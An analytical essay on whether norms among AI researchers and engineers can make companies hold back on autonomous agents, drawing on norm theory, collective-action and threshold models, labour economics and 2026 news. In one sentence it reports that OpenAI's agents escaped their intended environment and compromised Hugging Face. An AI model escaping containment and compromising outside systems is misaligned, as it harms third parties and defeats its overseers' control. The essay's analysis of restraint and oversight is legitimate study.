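# Whether norms among AI researchers and engineers can hold back autonomous agent development

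## What professional norms are and what they are asked to restrain

A professional norm is an expectation shared by people in the same line of work about what they will and will not do. Scientists, for example, expect one another not to invent data, and journalists expect one another to protect their sources. Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers and engineers have tried to establish similar norms, such as not helping to build weapons that pick their own targets. Some people now hope that such norms can make AI companies hold back on autonomous agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. This is an ambitious hope, because agents are worth a great deal of money and a company that holds back has no guarantee that its competitors will.

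### Norms, laws, contracts and company policies

McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, define a norm as a regularity in behaviour that rests at least partly on people's belief that the behaviour is right. They call a regularity without that belief a convention. Driving on the right starts as a convention because everybody wants to avoid a crash, but it soon becomes a norm as people come to see a driver on the left as immoral as well as foolish. Put simply, a norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce on one another through approval, shame or exclusion rather than law.

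Professional norms differ from laws, contracts and company policies in that nobody in particular writes them and nobody can repeal them. Police and courts enforce laws, even against people who never agreed to them. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, for as long as it runs, and a court can make a party who breaks it pay. A company policy binds employees because managers can discipline them, and managers can rewrite it whenever they choose.

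The same rule can exist in several forms at once. "We do not build weapons" might be a conviction among a company's engineers, a line in its published principles, a clause in a sales contract and, somewhere, a statute. When staff protest and the company adopts a policy in response, the norm has produced the policy, but later managers can drop the policy even if the staff's beliefs haven't changed.

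Norms can be strong. McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, lists cases that scholars have explained by norms, including the diamond industry's preference for enforcing its contracts without the courts. The penalties for breaking a norm range from gossip and insult to shunning, boycott and exclusion from the trade. McAdams and Rasmusen distinguish three feelings that discourage people from breaking norms. Guilt comes from breaking one's own moral rule and needs no witness. Disapproval hurts only if a person believes that others know what he did, so he can escape it by misbehaving in secret. Shame comes from falling short of other people's standards, whether or not they ever find out. Much AI development happens in secret, which weakens the effect of disapproval in particular. McAdams and Rasmusen also predict that if the material gain from breaking a norm rises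 while the guilt stays the same, more people will break it. This will matter a good deal in AI, where pay is very high.

Norms also depend on what people expect of each other. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), holds that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that others follow it and think it ought to be followed. Those beliefs can be wrong. In one study described in the entry, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Engineers in a laboratory could likewise all have private doubts while each thinks the others are content. This is one reason to write an open letter, since each signer can see from the signatures how many colleagues agree.

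The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has argued that norms are a difficult way to regulate conduct because there is no simple way to change one deliberately, whereas a legislature can change a law. Some norms do shift abruptly (smoking in company without asking is the usual example), but researchers understand these shifts poorly.

### Who carries a norm

A norm among "AI people" could belong to a workforce, a profession or a research community. A workforce is the people a company employs. It has leverage because managers need its labour, but only within that company. A profession includes everyone trained to do a kind of work, whoever employs them. In medicine and law, a professional body can expel a member, who then may not practise. AI engineering has no equivalent restriction, though some people want to create one through licensing. A research community consists of the people who publish in a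 field, review one another's papers and attend the same conferences. It can refuse a paper or a collaboration, and it largely decides who has a good reputation.

Many researchers belong to all three groups, which is partly why writers treat them as one. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses a deliberately broad category that includes researchers, engineers, faculty, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers. He analyses these people both as employees, who can bargain, and as an "epistemic community", meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy aim. Such a community can influence governments, as nuclear scientists and strategists did over the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An engineer who resigns in protest loses her influence within the workforce, but she is still a member of the research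 community and can still review papers.

### What an autonomous agent is

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, while an agent takes the actions itself. For example, a programmer using Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, might type that the login page fails on phones and ask for a fix. The agent reads the project's files, guesses the cause, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message, tries again, and eventually reports that the page works.

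How autonomously Claude Code works depends on its settings. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch that off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

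There is no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. They complain that people use "agent" for a program that calls a tool, a program that pursues a long objective by itself and a program that adapts over time. In its usage study, Anthropic counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which would include an assistant that asks permission at every step. The narrower sense, in which a system takes many steps without approval for each, is the one that matters for restraint.

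Autonomy is also different from ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a choice developers make. They name five levels after the user's role, from lowest to highest autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and the agent helps when called on, while an observer watches the agent work. The same model with the same tools can operate at any of these levels, and a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy.

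Companies build agents because customers want work done, not just advice. In another 2026 study, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers keep their code, had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Approving every step takes up the time customers are paying to save and becomes impractical on long tasks, so a company whose agent stops to ask for approval can lose sales to one whose agent carries on.

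### Costly restraint and the collective-action problem

Costly restraint means giving up something valuable that a rival remains free to take. A company does not show it by declining a contract nobody wanted or by postponing a product because it does not work yet.

Restraint through professional norms runs into the collective-action problem, in which a group would be better off if everyone contributed, yet each member does better by leaving it to the others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic statement of the problem in 1965. As the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts, he challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses pollution as its standard example, since each person can enjoy the cleaner air that other people's efforts produce.

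Suppose five companies sell agents, and each could limit what its agents do unsupervised. Each company that adopts the limit loses 3 units of profit but makes a serious accident less likely. That reduction in risk is worth 1 unit to each of the five, since an accident would bring bad press and new regulation on all of them. A company that adopts the limit alone pays 3 and gets back 1, so it loses 2. If all five adopt it, each pays 3 and gets back 5, so each gains 2. But a company whose four rivals have adopted the limit gains 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. Staying out is better by 2 units whatever the others do, so no company adopts the limit and all five gain nothing.

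A norm could change this calculation by penalizing a company that stays out. If good engineers refuse to work for that company, and this costs it more than 2 units, it does better to join. If the market then grows until the limit costs each company 4 units, the five companies would still each gain 1 from a common limit, but the penalty would have to exceed 3. A norm that was strong enough last year may therefore fail this year even if nobody's convictions have weakened.

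The same problem arises among individual engineers. An engineer who refuses an assignment risks her own career, while any benefit is shared by everyone. If a colleague takes over the assignment the next day, there may be no benefit. Her work is replaceable to the extent that this happens.

Olson did allow exceptions. He thought groups could act together if they were quite small, or if coercion or "some other special device" made individuals serve the common interest.

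### Exit and voice

An employee who objects to her company's conduct can leave, or she can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. For an AI researcher, exit means resigning or turning down the job. Voice includes writing internal memos, petitioning, and refusing one assignment while continuing to work on others.

Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally cost a person nothing unless loyalty held them back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later called this good reasoning for normal times, but the 1970 protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State University shootings reminded him that it does not always hold. Exit and voice also affect each other. A manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from somebody who could quickly find another job, but if the people who object most all leave, those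 who remain have less to complain about.

### Four things a norm might restrain

People who speak of restraint in AI may mean any of four things, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Military and surveillance uses of AI are the most familiar things that professional norms are asked to restrain. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. The word "autonomous" can cause confusion here, because campaigners have sought since 2013 to ban "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which select and kill targets by themselves. Coding agents are also autonomous, but that campaign does not concern them. An engineer who refuses all weapons work can still spend ten years making office software that needs less and less supervision. A company that gives up a military or surveillance use loses one customer or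 contract and keeps the rest of its business.

Companies would give up much more by slowing development. This kind of restraint, often called pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, across companies or countries. A company that slows down alone falls behind in everything it sells, so the arithmetic of the five companies applies most directly here.

A norm could instead apply to the degree of autonomy designed into a product, such as whether approval is on by default, how long the agent may run unattended, and what it may never do without asking. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers have argued against developing fully autonomous agents at all. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled the economics of the choice at its extremes. In one scenario, AI is restricted to tools that assist people. In the other, agents do tasks at least as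 well as humans and can replicate themselves. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, which makes the norm hard to state. Scholars of norms have argued that the cooperative norms likely to develop in close-knit groups are simple. "Do not work on weapons" is simple, but a rule about how much autonomy is too much could not be stated as briefly, particularly when experts disagree about what an agent is and customers can change the settings.

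Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development stopped, dispute that developers have this choice. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wishing it, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. Feng and colleagues' view implies that a company can reduce autonomy by giving up some convenience while keeping its capable model. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the only dependable way to get less autonomy is to build less capable AI, so a norm limiting autonomy would also have to slow the development of more capable AI.

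Finally, norms are asked to restrain the release of agents without safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may touch, human approval for risky steps, and testing before launch. This restraint burdens a company the least, since it delays or restricts a product without cancelling it. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that 80% of the actions agents took through its public API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Self-interest could explain this, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, and McAdams and Rasmusen advise checking for that explanation before crediting a norm.

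### The claim and three positions on it

People disagree about whether norms among AI researchers and engineers can make companies accept costly restraint on autonomous agents. Supporters of the idea argue that skilled researchers are so few, and so hard to replace, that companies must give way when enough of them refuse to do the work, which amounts to Olson's exception for small groups. Sceptics argue that competition defeats refusal, because another engineer will take the assignment or another company will build the agent. Advocates of licensing argue that norms will bind only when a profession can expel the people who break them, so they rely on Olson's other exception, coercion.

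## The case that scarce researchers can impose restraint

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) until August 2026, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose work led to outcomes they disagreed with. He said researchers were so scarce that each of them had a lot of power. This is some evidence of their power because it came from an employer, though an employer competing for researchers also had reason to flatter them.

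Belfield begins his study of AI activism with that remark. He asks why activists, acting as experts and as employees, won several disputes between 2013 and 2019, including the one over Project Maven, and whether they will keep winning.

### Experts and employees

Belfield takes his conditions for persuasion from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. Experts are more likely to persuade when an issue is uncertain and has the public's attention, when they understand the decision-makers and can reach them, and when policy is still at an early or technical stage. They also need to be credible and more united than their opponents. The last condition is "policy field coherence", which means that the issue involves technical systems, respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.

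In 2020 Belfield thought the AI community met these conditions fairly well, but he expected its influence to shrink as the subject lost its novelty and the terms of debate became fixed. He also thought the case against autonomous weapons was weaker because campaigners would have no figures on the harm they did until armies deployed them. People arguing for restraint on agents have more evidence, because companies have already deployed agents widely and some have gone wrong in public. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

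Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other party by failing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Of the five factors labour scholars use to predict who will win, he finds that four favour the researchers. Technology products need constant maintenance, so managers cannot sit out a dispute, and a company that sells to the public worries more about its image than a firm such as Palantir, which relies on large clients. Replacements are hard to find, and a laboratory cannot keep going with a skeleton crew. Demand for researchers exceeded supply, as their salaries showed. Researchers also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, went against them. Few belonged to unions,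 and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they had left.

Belfield warned that this success depended on a shared culture and a shortage of talent, and that both could erode. Universities were training more people, and newcomers who hadn't spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older researchers' sense of responsibility. He thought neither outcome was certain, because demand could grow faster than supply and ethics courses might make the next generation more willing to object.

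### When a company gives way

These factors fit into a rough rule. Suppose some of a company's staff object to a project. Managers who care only about money will give way when:

expected departures × cost of each departure > value of the project + cost of giving way

When researchers threaten to quit over a project, managers usually expect fewer to leave than make the threat. For each person who leaves, the company has to find a replacement, and work goes undone in the meantime. If the company gives way, it loses the project. It may also have to break promises to customers, and staff who have won once may try again.

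A company might give way to its staff before anybody resigns, so a lack of resignations doesn't prove that the staff have no influence. John Hicks made a similar argument about strikes in 1932. In his model, which Pantsios and Polachek (2017) summarise, an employer weighs the output it would lose in a strike against the profits it would lose by paying higher wages. Hicks argued that if strikes were costly, both sides would pay to renegotiate rather than have one.

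Here is the rule with invented figures, for a laboratory that has 1,000 researchers and loses $4 million each time one leaves.

| What staff demand | Value of what the company gives up | Cost of giving way | Departures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one military contract | $50 million | $30 million | More than 20 |
| Keep human approval in a new agent | $400 million | $100 million | More than 125 |
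| Slow all development, alone | $9.9 billion | $100 million | More than 2,500 |
| Slow all development, in step with rivals | $900 million | $100 million | More than 250 |

If 300 researchers sign a petition about the agent and managers expect one in five to leave, the laboratory expects to lose 60 people and $240 million, so it goes ahead. If managers expect half to leave, the expected loss is $600 million and the laboratory keeps the approval step. The same staff could stop the military contract much more easily. Even if all of them quit, they could not make the laboratory slow down while its rivals continued, but they might make it slow down alongside its rivals, because it would not lose customers to those rivals.

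A single cost per departure is too simple, because the cost probably rises as more people leave and those who remain eventually can't run the organization. Even at a fixed $50 million for each leading researcher lost, eleven of them could save the approval step.

It is hard to say how much it harms a laboratory when researchers actually leave. A Semafor columnist judged that losing top researchers often damages a laboratory's publicity more than its operations. But Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that some sources at Google said low morale was part of the reason its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind. Staff had been pushing back against the company, and several top researchers had left. Those researchers went to competing laboratories, so their departures hurt Google without obviously slowing anyone else.

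The clearest case of the rule at work comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) attributed the board's defeat to the threat of a brain drain. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, so staff could leave at little risk and their threat was credible. But those employees wanted Altman back and did not object to OpenAI's products, so they could have continued the same work at Microsoft. Someone who objects to autonomous agents altogether has fewer places to go, because the other leading laboratories are building them too.

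### Why a public list can matter more than private opinion

Whether a researcher leaves, or even complains, depends partly on how many others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of other people who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits for 30 others.

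Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first rioter. Although 99 of the 100 people are the same, a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

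Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Crowds with the same average threshold can therefore behave very differently. Granovetter also modeled crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that, nearly everybody did.

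The reasoning about rioters also applies to 100 engineers deciding whether to refuse to remove an agent's approval step. A confidential survey might find that 99 of them would refuse under some circumstances, yet only one might do so. Engineers' private opinions can't influence their colleagues until those colleagues can see them. For example, an engineer who would refuse once ten colleagues had will stay quiet if she has heard of only four refusals, even if thirty people have refused. She would join them if the thirty put their names on a public list.

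Talking to colleagues is a poor substitute for the list. Barbera and Jackson (2019) point out in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* that people tend to meet others who share their preferences. A safety researcher may therefore overestimate how many people agree with her, while a doubter on a product team may think he is alone.

People who know one another's opinions may still fail to act together. Suppose Ana and Ben would each refuse an assignment only if the other did. Ana hears from a friend that Ben is willing, but she doesn't know whether Ben has heard the same about her. If he hasn't, he will do the work, so she can't rely on him and does the work as well. They need common knowledge, which means that each knows the other is willing, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* showed that cliques, groups in which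 everyone communicates with everyone else, can supply this knowledge. Employees of competing companies are rarely in one clique, but they can all read the same web page. In a joint letter about military uses of AI in February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff argued that the Pentagon's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

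The names on a list can matter as well as the total. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people out of 100 have joined. She knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 have joined. If she counts each friend twice, she sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins too. An anonymous signature adds to the total without telling anyone which of their friends has signed. But signing by name is riskier, so some people will sign only anonymously. Of the 1,134 first-day signatories of the July 2026 staff statement, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

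Quitting is riskier than signing. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a researcher with a mortgage and unvested shares presumably has a higher threshold for resigning than for signing. Suppose 100 engineers have thresholds for signing that run from 0 to 99, one at each number, and each engineer's threshold for quitting is 20 higher. All 100 sign, but none quits because nobody is willing to go first. Managers who understand this will expect almost no departures, however many people sign. Signers could change that expectation by pledging to resign once a stated number of colleagues have made the same pledge.

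### The 2026 form of the argument

Maria Curi (2026) makes the boldest recent version of the optimists' case in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. She argues that any deal the companies strike, with the Trump administration or with one another, will also have to "pass muster" with their top scientists, because scarcity has pushed pay for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

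Her main example is Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise unlimited money). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the group, and on 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Brockman later scrapped plans to give another $25 million. Garrison Lovely (2026), drawing on internal messages, credited staff pressure for the reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI has also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and staff told Curi that they had helped turn the company away from resisting regulation.

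Besides facing staff pressure, executives were adapting to a political backlash, sources close to the companies told Curi. OpenAI attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. One of the super PAC's operatives has described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", so the June post may have overstated the company's distance from the group. In any case, giving up a $25 million donation would cost a company much less than giving up a successful agent.

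Belfield's appendix describes employees as "veto players", people whose agreement a change requires. In 2020 most AI researchers did not work on autonomous weapons, and the government needed their consent to change that. But a veto preserves the status quo, and companies are already building agents. Scientists who can block a bad agreement on pacing therefore cannot use the same veto to produce a good one. To do that they have to threaten to withdraw their work, so the departures rule applies again.

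There is still a good case for optimism, because some top scientists already want a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Staff at several companies are also asking for a joint slowdown, which would hurt each company less than slowing down alone. The July signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to slow down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the invented figures above, winning a joint slowdown would take more than 250 departures, compared with more than 2,500 for a company to slow down alone.

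### Thresholds can also lock in silence

The threshold model can also explain why nothing happens. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so they all wait, although they are far more willing to act than Granovetter's first crowd, which riots. Granovetter calculated that a group of 100 people drawn at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds has a 37% chance of containing nobody willing to start. Two laboratories whose staff hold the same views could therefore behave quite differently by chance.

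Something similar may be happening at the leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people willing to talk to a reporter can't establish how common the view is. They could have stayed anonymous because the information was confidential, since hundreds of employees had put their names to a general statement on pacing in July.

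Silence like this can break suddenly. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that people occasionally act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it. A very small amount of this randomness could start a cascade in a group that would otherwise not have acted, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues then endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs. Managers can also make people more cautious, whether or not they intend to. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which gave anyone there who was thinking of speaking out a reason to wait until more colleagues had done so.

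## The case that refusal gives way to competition

Sceptics can accept that researchers are scarce and still doubt that they can stop agent development, because customers still want the product after an engineer refuses to build it. The sceptics' case depends on how easily someone else can take over her work.

### The developer's dilemma

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe a company whose hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities. Fixing the tool may make it perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example is a generalised version of conversations at conferences, where developers have asked the three researchers whether they should risk their jobs over such problems.

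Society wants ethical AI, while the company wants to make a profit and survive in its market. The developer mainly wants to keep her job, but she also wants ethical AI because she lives in that society.

Strümke and colleagues describe the dilemma without numbers, so the payoffs here are illustrative. Suppose an engineer's job is worth 10 to her, and she suffers 4, as a member of the public, if her company ships an agent without an approval step. If she refuses while her colleagues do the work, she loses her job and the agent ships anyway. If all the engineers refuse, the company can't replace them and drops the plan. If only she is willing, the company pays her a bonus of 5 to do the work.

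| | Her colleagues refuse | Her colleagues do the work |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 10 | −4 |
| She does the work | 11 | 6 |

In a prisoner's dilemma over whether to build autonomous agents, an engineer does better by doing the work, whatever her colleagues decide. They all reason the same way, so each gets a payoff of 6, when each could have had 10 if they had all refused.

Without the bonus, an engineer who broke ranks would get 6 instead of 11, so she would refuse as long as she trusted the others to refuse, and a public list of names could give her that trust. Once the bonus exceeds her own share of the harm, which is 4, the list stops helping, because she can sign it and then take the money. Her colleagues' contempt might still hold her back if it lowered her payoff by more than 1, but managers can always offer a larger bonus.

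*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics (2023)*, a study of people who push for ethics work inside technology companies, found that they carry the risk as individuals. One participant said that being very loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. The companies relied on these workers to raise problems, though a fixed process might have done so more consistently.

Strümke and colleagues see a similar dilemma among companies, though they acknowledge that ethical development sometimes helps sales. They would start with developers, because a company can't be tempted by unethical work if nobody will do it. To that end, they propose organizing developers into a single licensed profession.

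### What doctors have that developers lack

Doctors face pressure from employers too, but a doctor who refuses to do something unethical can usually expect other doctors to refuse as well. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asks why medical ethics binds doctors in this way. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medicine. He argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

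One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors share a common aim. They disagree about what health is, but they all work for the patient and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and in a private company their main fiduciary duty is to shareholders. Agents make a common aim even harder to establish, because the customer may want fewer interruptions, while the person the agent harms may not be a customer at all.

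Medicine also has a long professional history, and terrible failures have forced it to change. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations, and in Mittelstadt's view they had no comparable history.

Medicine also has ethics committees, professional boards and precedents to help doctors decide what a principle requires in a particular case. AI developers have no proven way to turn a principle like "be fair" into a design decision, and reasonable people disagree about what fairness is. "Keep a human in control" has the same problem. One engineer might take it to mean that a person must approve every step, and another might think that a person watching a screen is enough.

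Finally, medicine holds people to account through malpractice suits and expulsion, whereas the two big professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, have no penalty that stops anyone working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

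This is a strong argument against vague principles but a weaker one against refusals, since an engineer needs no theory of fairness to decline to remove an approval step. Mittelstadt found "some cause for hope" in the protests at Google, though he expected people who put the public before their company to suffer serious personal consequences. But engineers can hardly feel guilty about harm they never hear of, and Mittelstadt points out that developers may never learn how their design choices affected anyone. He adds that it is usually impossible to trace a fault to one member of a large team.

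### How much of the work a refusal removes

Economists would expect the crudest version of the sceptics' case, that a refusal changes nothing because somebody else does all the work instead, to hold only in special cases.

Suppose a share s of the engineers who could build agents refuse to do so at any pay. The supply elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which the other engineers increase their work when pay rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which companies cut back on the work they buy when pay rises by 1%. Let w be pay and L the amount of work, both measured against their levels before the refusals. Then:

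- engineers offer L = (1 − s) × w^e
- companies buy L = w^(−d)
- the two are equal when w = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(e + d))

If s = 0.2, e = 1 and d = 0.5, pay rises by a factor of 1.25^(1/1.5), or about 16%, and the work done falls by about 7%. Higher pay makes up nearly two thirds of the work lost to refusal by attracting people from other jobs and getting longer hours out of those who stayed. The companies' total pay bill rises by about 8%. These variations, each with a fifth of engineers refusing, show that the result depends heavily on the elasticities.

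| Situation | e | d | Pay | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can learn the job quickly | 4 | 0.5 | +5% | −2% |
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | +16% | −7% |
| Companies readily cut back when pay rises | 1 | 2 | +8% | −14% |
| Nobody else can learn the job | 0 | 0.5 | +56% | −20% |

When one person refuses, the fraction of her work that stays undone is about d/(e + d), which is a third in the main example. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same ratio to argue that people exaggerate how replaceable they are. In a comment on that post, Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. Nobody has measured the ratio for engineers who build agents, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* says economists know little about these elasticities in individual industries.

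The example also assumes that there are many companies and many engineers of roughly equal skill, and that pay can adjust freely. If a famous laboratory has qualified applicants waiting at its current pay, it can fill an ordinary vacancy at no extra cost, and the refusal does not reduce its workforce. The figures cover only human work, so a company that can give some of the work to AI systems loses less than the figures show.

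Refusals have much more effect when only a few people have the necessary skills. 80,000 Hours thinks the market model does not hold for highly specialised jobs, where one person's decision may change the number of people employed by close to one. Some companies also practise what Kuhn calls threshold hiring, in which they hire everyone who is good enough and leave the other places empty. One commenter on his post doubted that this makes much difference in the long run, because employers will lower the threshold if enough people leave. If a project needs all twelve members of a team, any one of them can hold it up until somebody else learns her job.

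Some evidence suggests that refusals push up pay. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with wages. Pay was between 7% and 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, after they controlled for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties. Weapons and tobacco companies may pay more for other reasons.

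The same researchers therefore set up small labour markets in a laboratory. In some, the job was to give a client good advice. In others, it was to dishonestly recommend the one option that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. Workers in the honest markets ended up filling six jobs a round. In the dishonest markets, the average stayed below four, and pay stayed higher through all 15 rounds. The effect is larger than sceptics would predict, but each market had only six workers and nobody else could join.

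### Who is left after the objectors leave

Refusal can also weaken later refusals. Hirschman got his idea of exit and voice from the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly even though they faced competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains that the businesses most likely to complain had moved their cargo to the trucks, and the managers of the subsidised railway cared little about the lost revenue. Labaree (2021), in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, describes these departures as a safety valve, since they took the angriest customers away.

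The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose 40 of its 100 engineers object to unsupervised agents, and half of the objectors leave each year. The company's position is now well known, so only one in ten of their replacements objects. After a year there are 22 objectors, and after two years about 12. An engineer who would sign a petition only after 30 colleagues had will now never sign, though her opinion has not changed.

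People who leave over safety also tend to stay in the industry. In 2024 the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job" at Anthropic. Lawfare pointed out that safety staff who left OpenAI gave up access to what were then the best systems to study, and arguably the best place from which to sound an alarm. It added that their willingness to give up so much was itself a warning.

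When researchers leave in this way, the more careful company may become stronger, and Fortune suggested that a record on safety could become an advantage in hiring. If so, careless companies would be at a disadvantage, but the industry as a whole would lose nobody, just as it kept the researchers who left Google.

### "Someone less careful will do it"

Replaceability also gives people a reason to take a job they disapprove of. MacAskill (2014) defends this reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines an altruist, Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The person who would otherwise have taken the job probably wouldn't have cared about emissions, so Sophie may cause less pollution than he would have. She can also give away much of her salary. MacAskill's real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately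 ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right. Let p be the chance that the work goes ahead without her. On a simple count of harm, she should take the job only if:

harm if she does the work < p × harm if her replacement does it

With the elasticities in the main example, p is about two thirds, so she has to do at least a third less harm than the replacement would. She also needs a job that lets her reduce the harm, and she has to keep wanting to reduce it after years among colleagues who don't. MacAskill takes the risk of losing that motivation seriously and suggests that people announce their intentions publicly, so that they would be embarrassed to abandon them.

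For a top researcher the calculation may come out the other way. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) notes that the best candidate is often much better than the next best, so if the work is harmful, she may do more harm than her replacement would. The post withdrew and apologised for some of the organisation's earlier, simpler statements on replaceability. It also objected on moral grounds that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog complained that the replaceability argument has no moral limit on what it can justify. MacAskill does rule out careers such as hitman or concentration camp guard, but his limit still allows a lot of harmful work.

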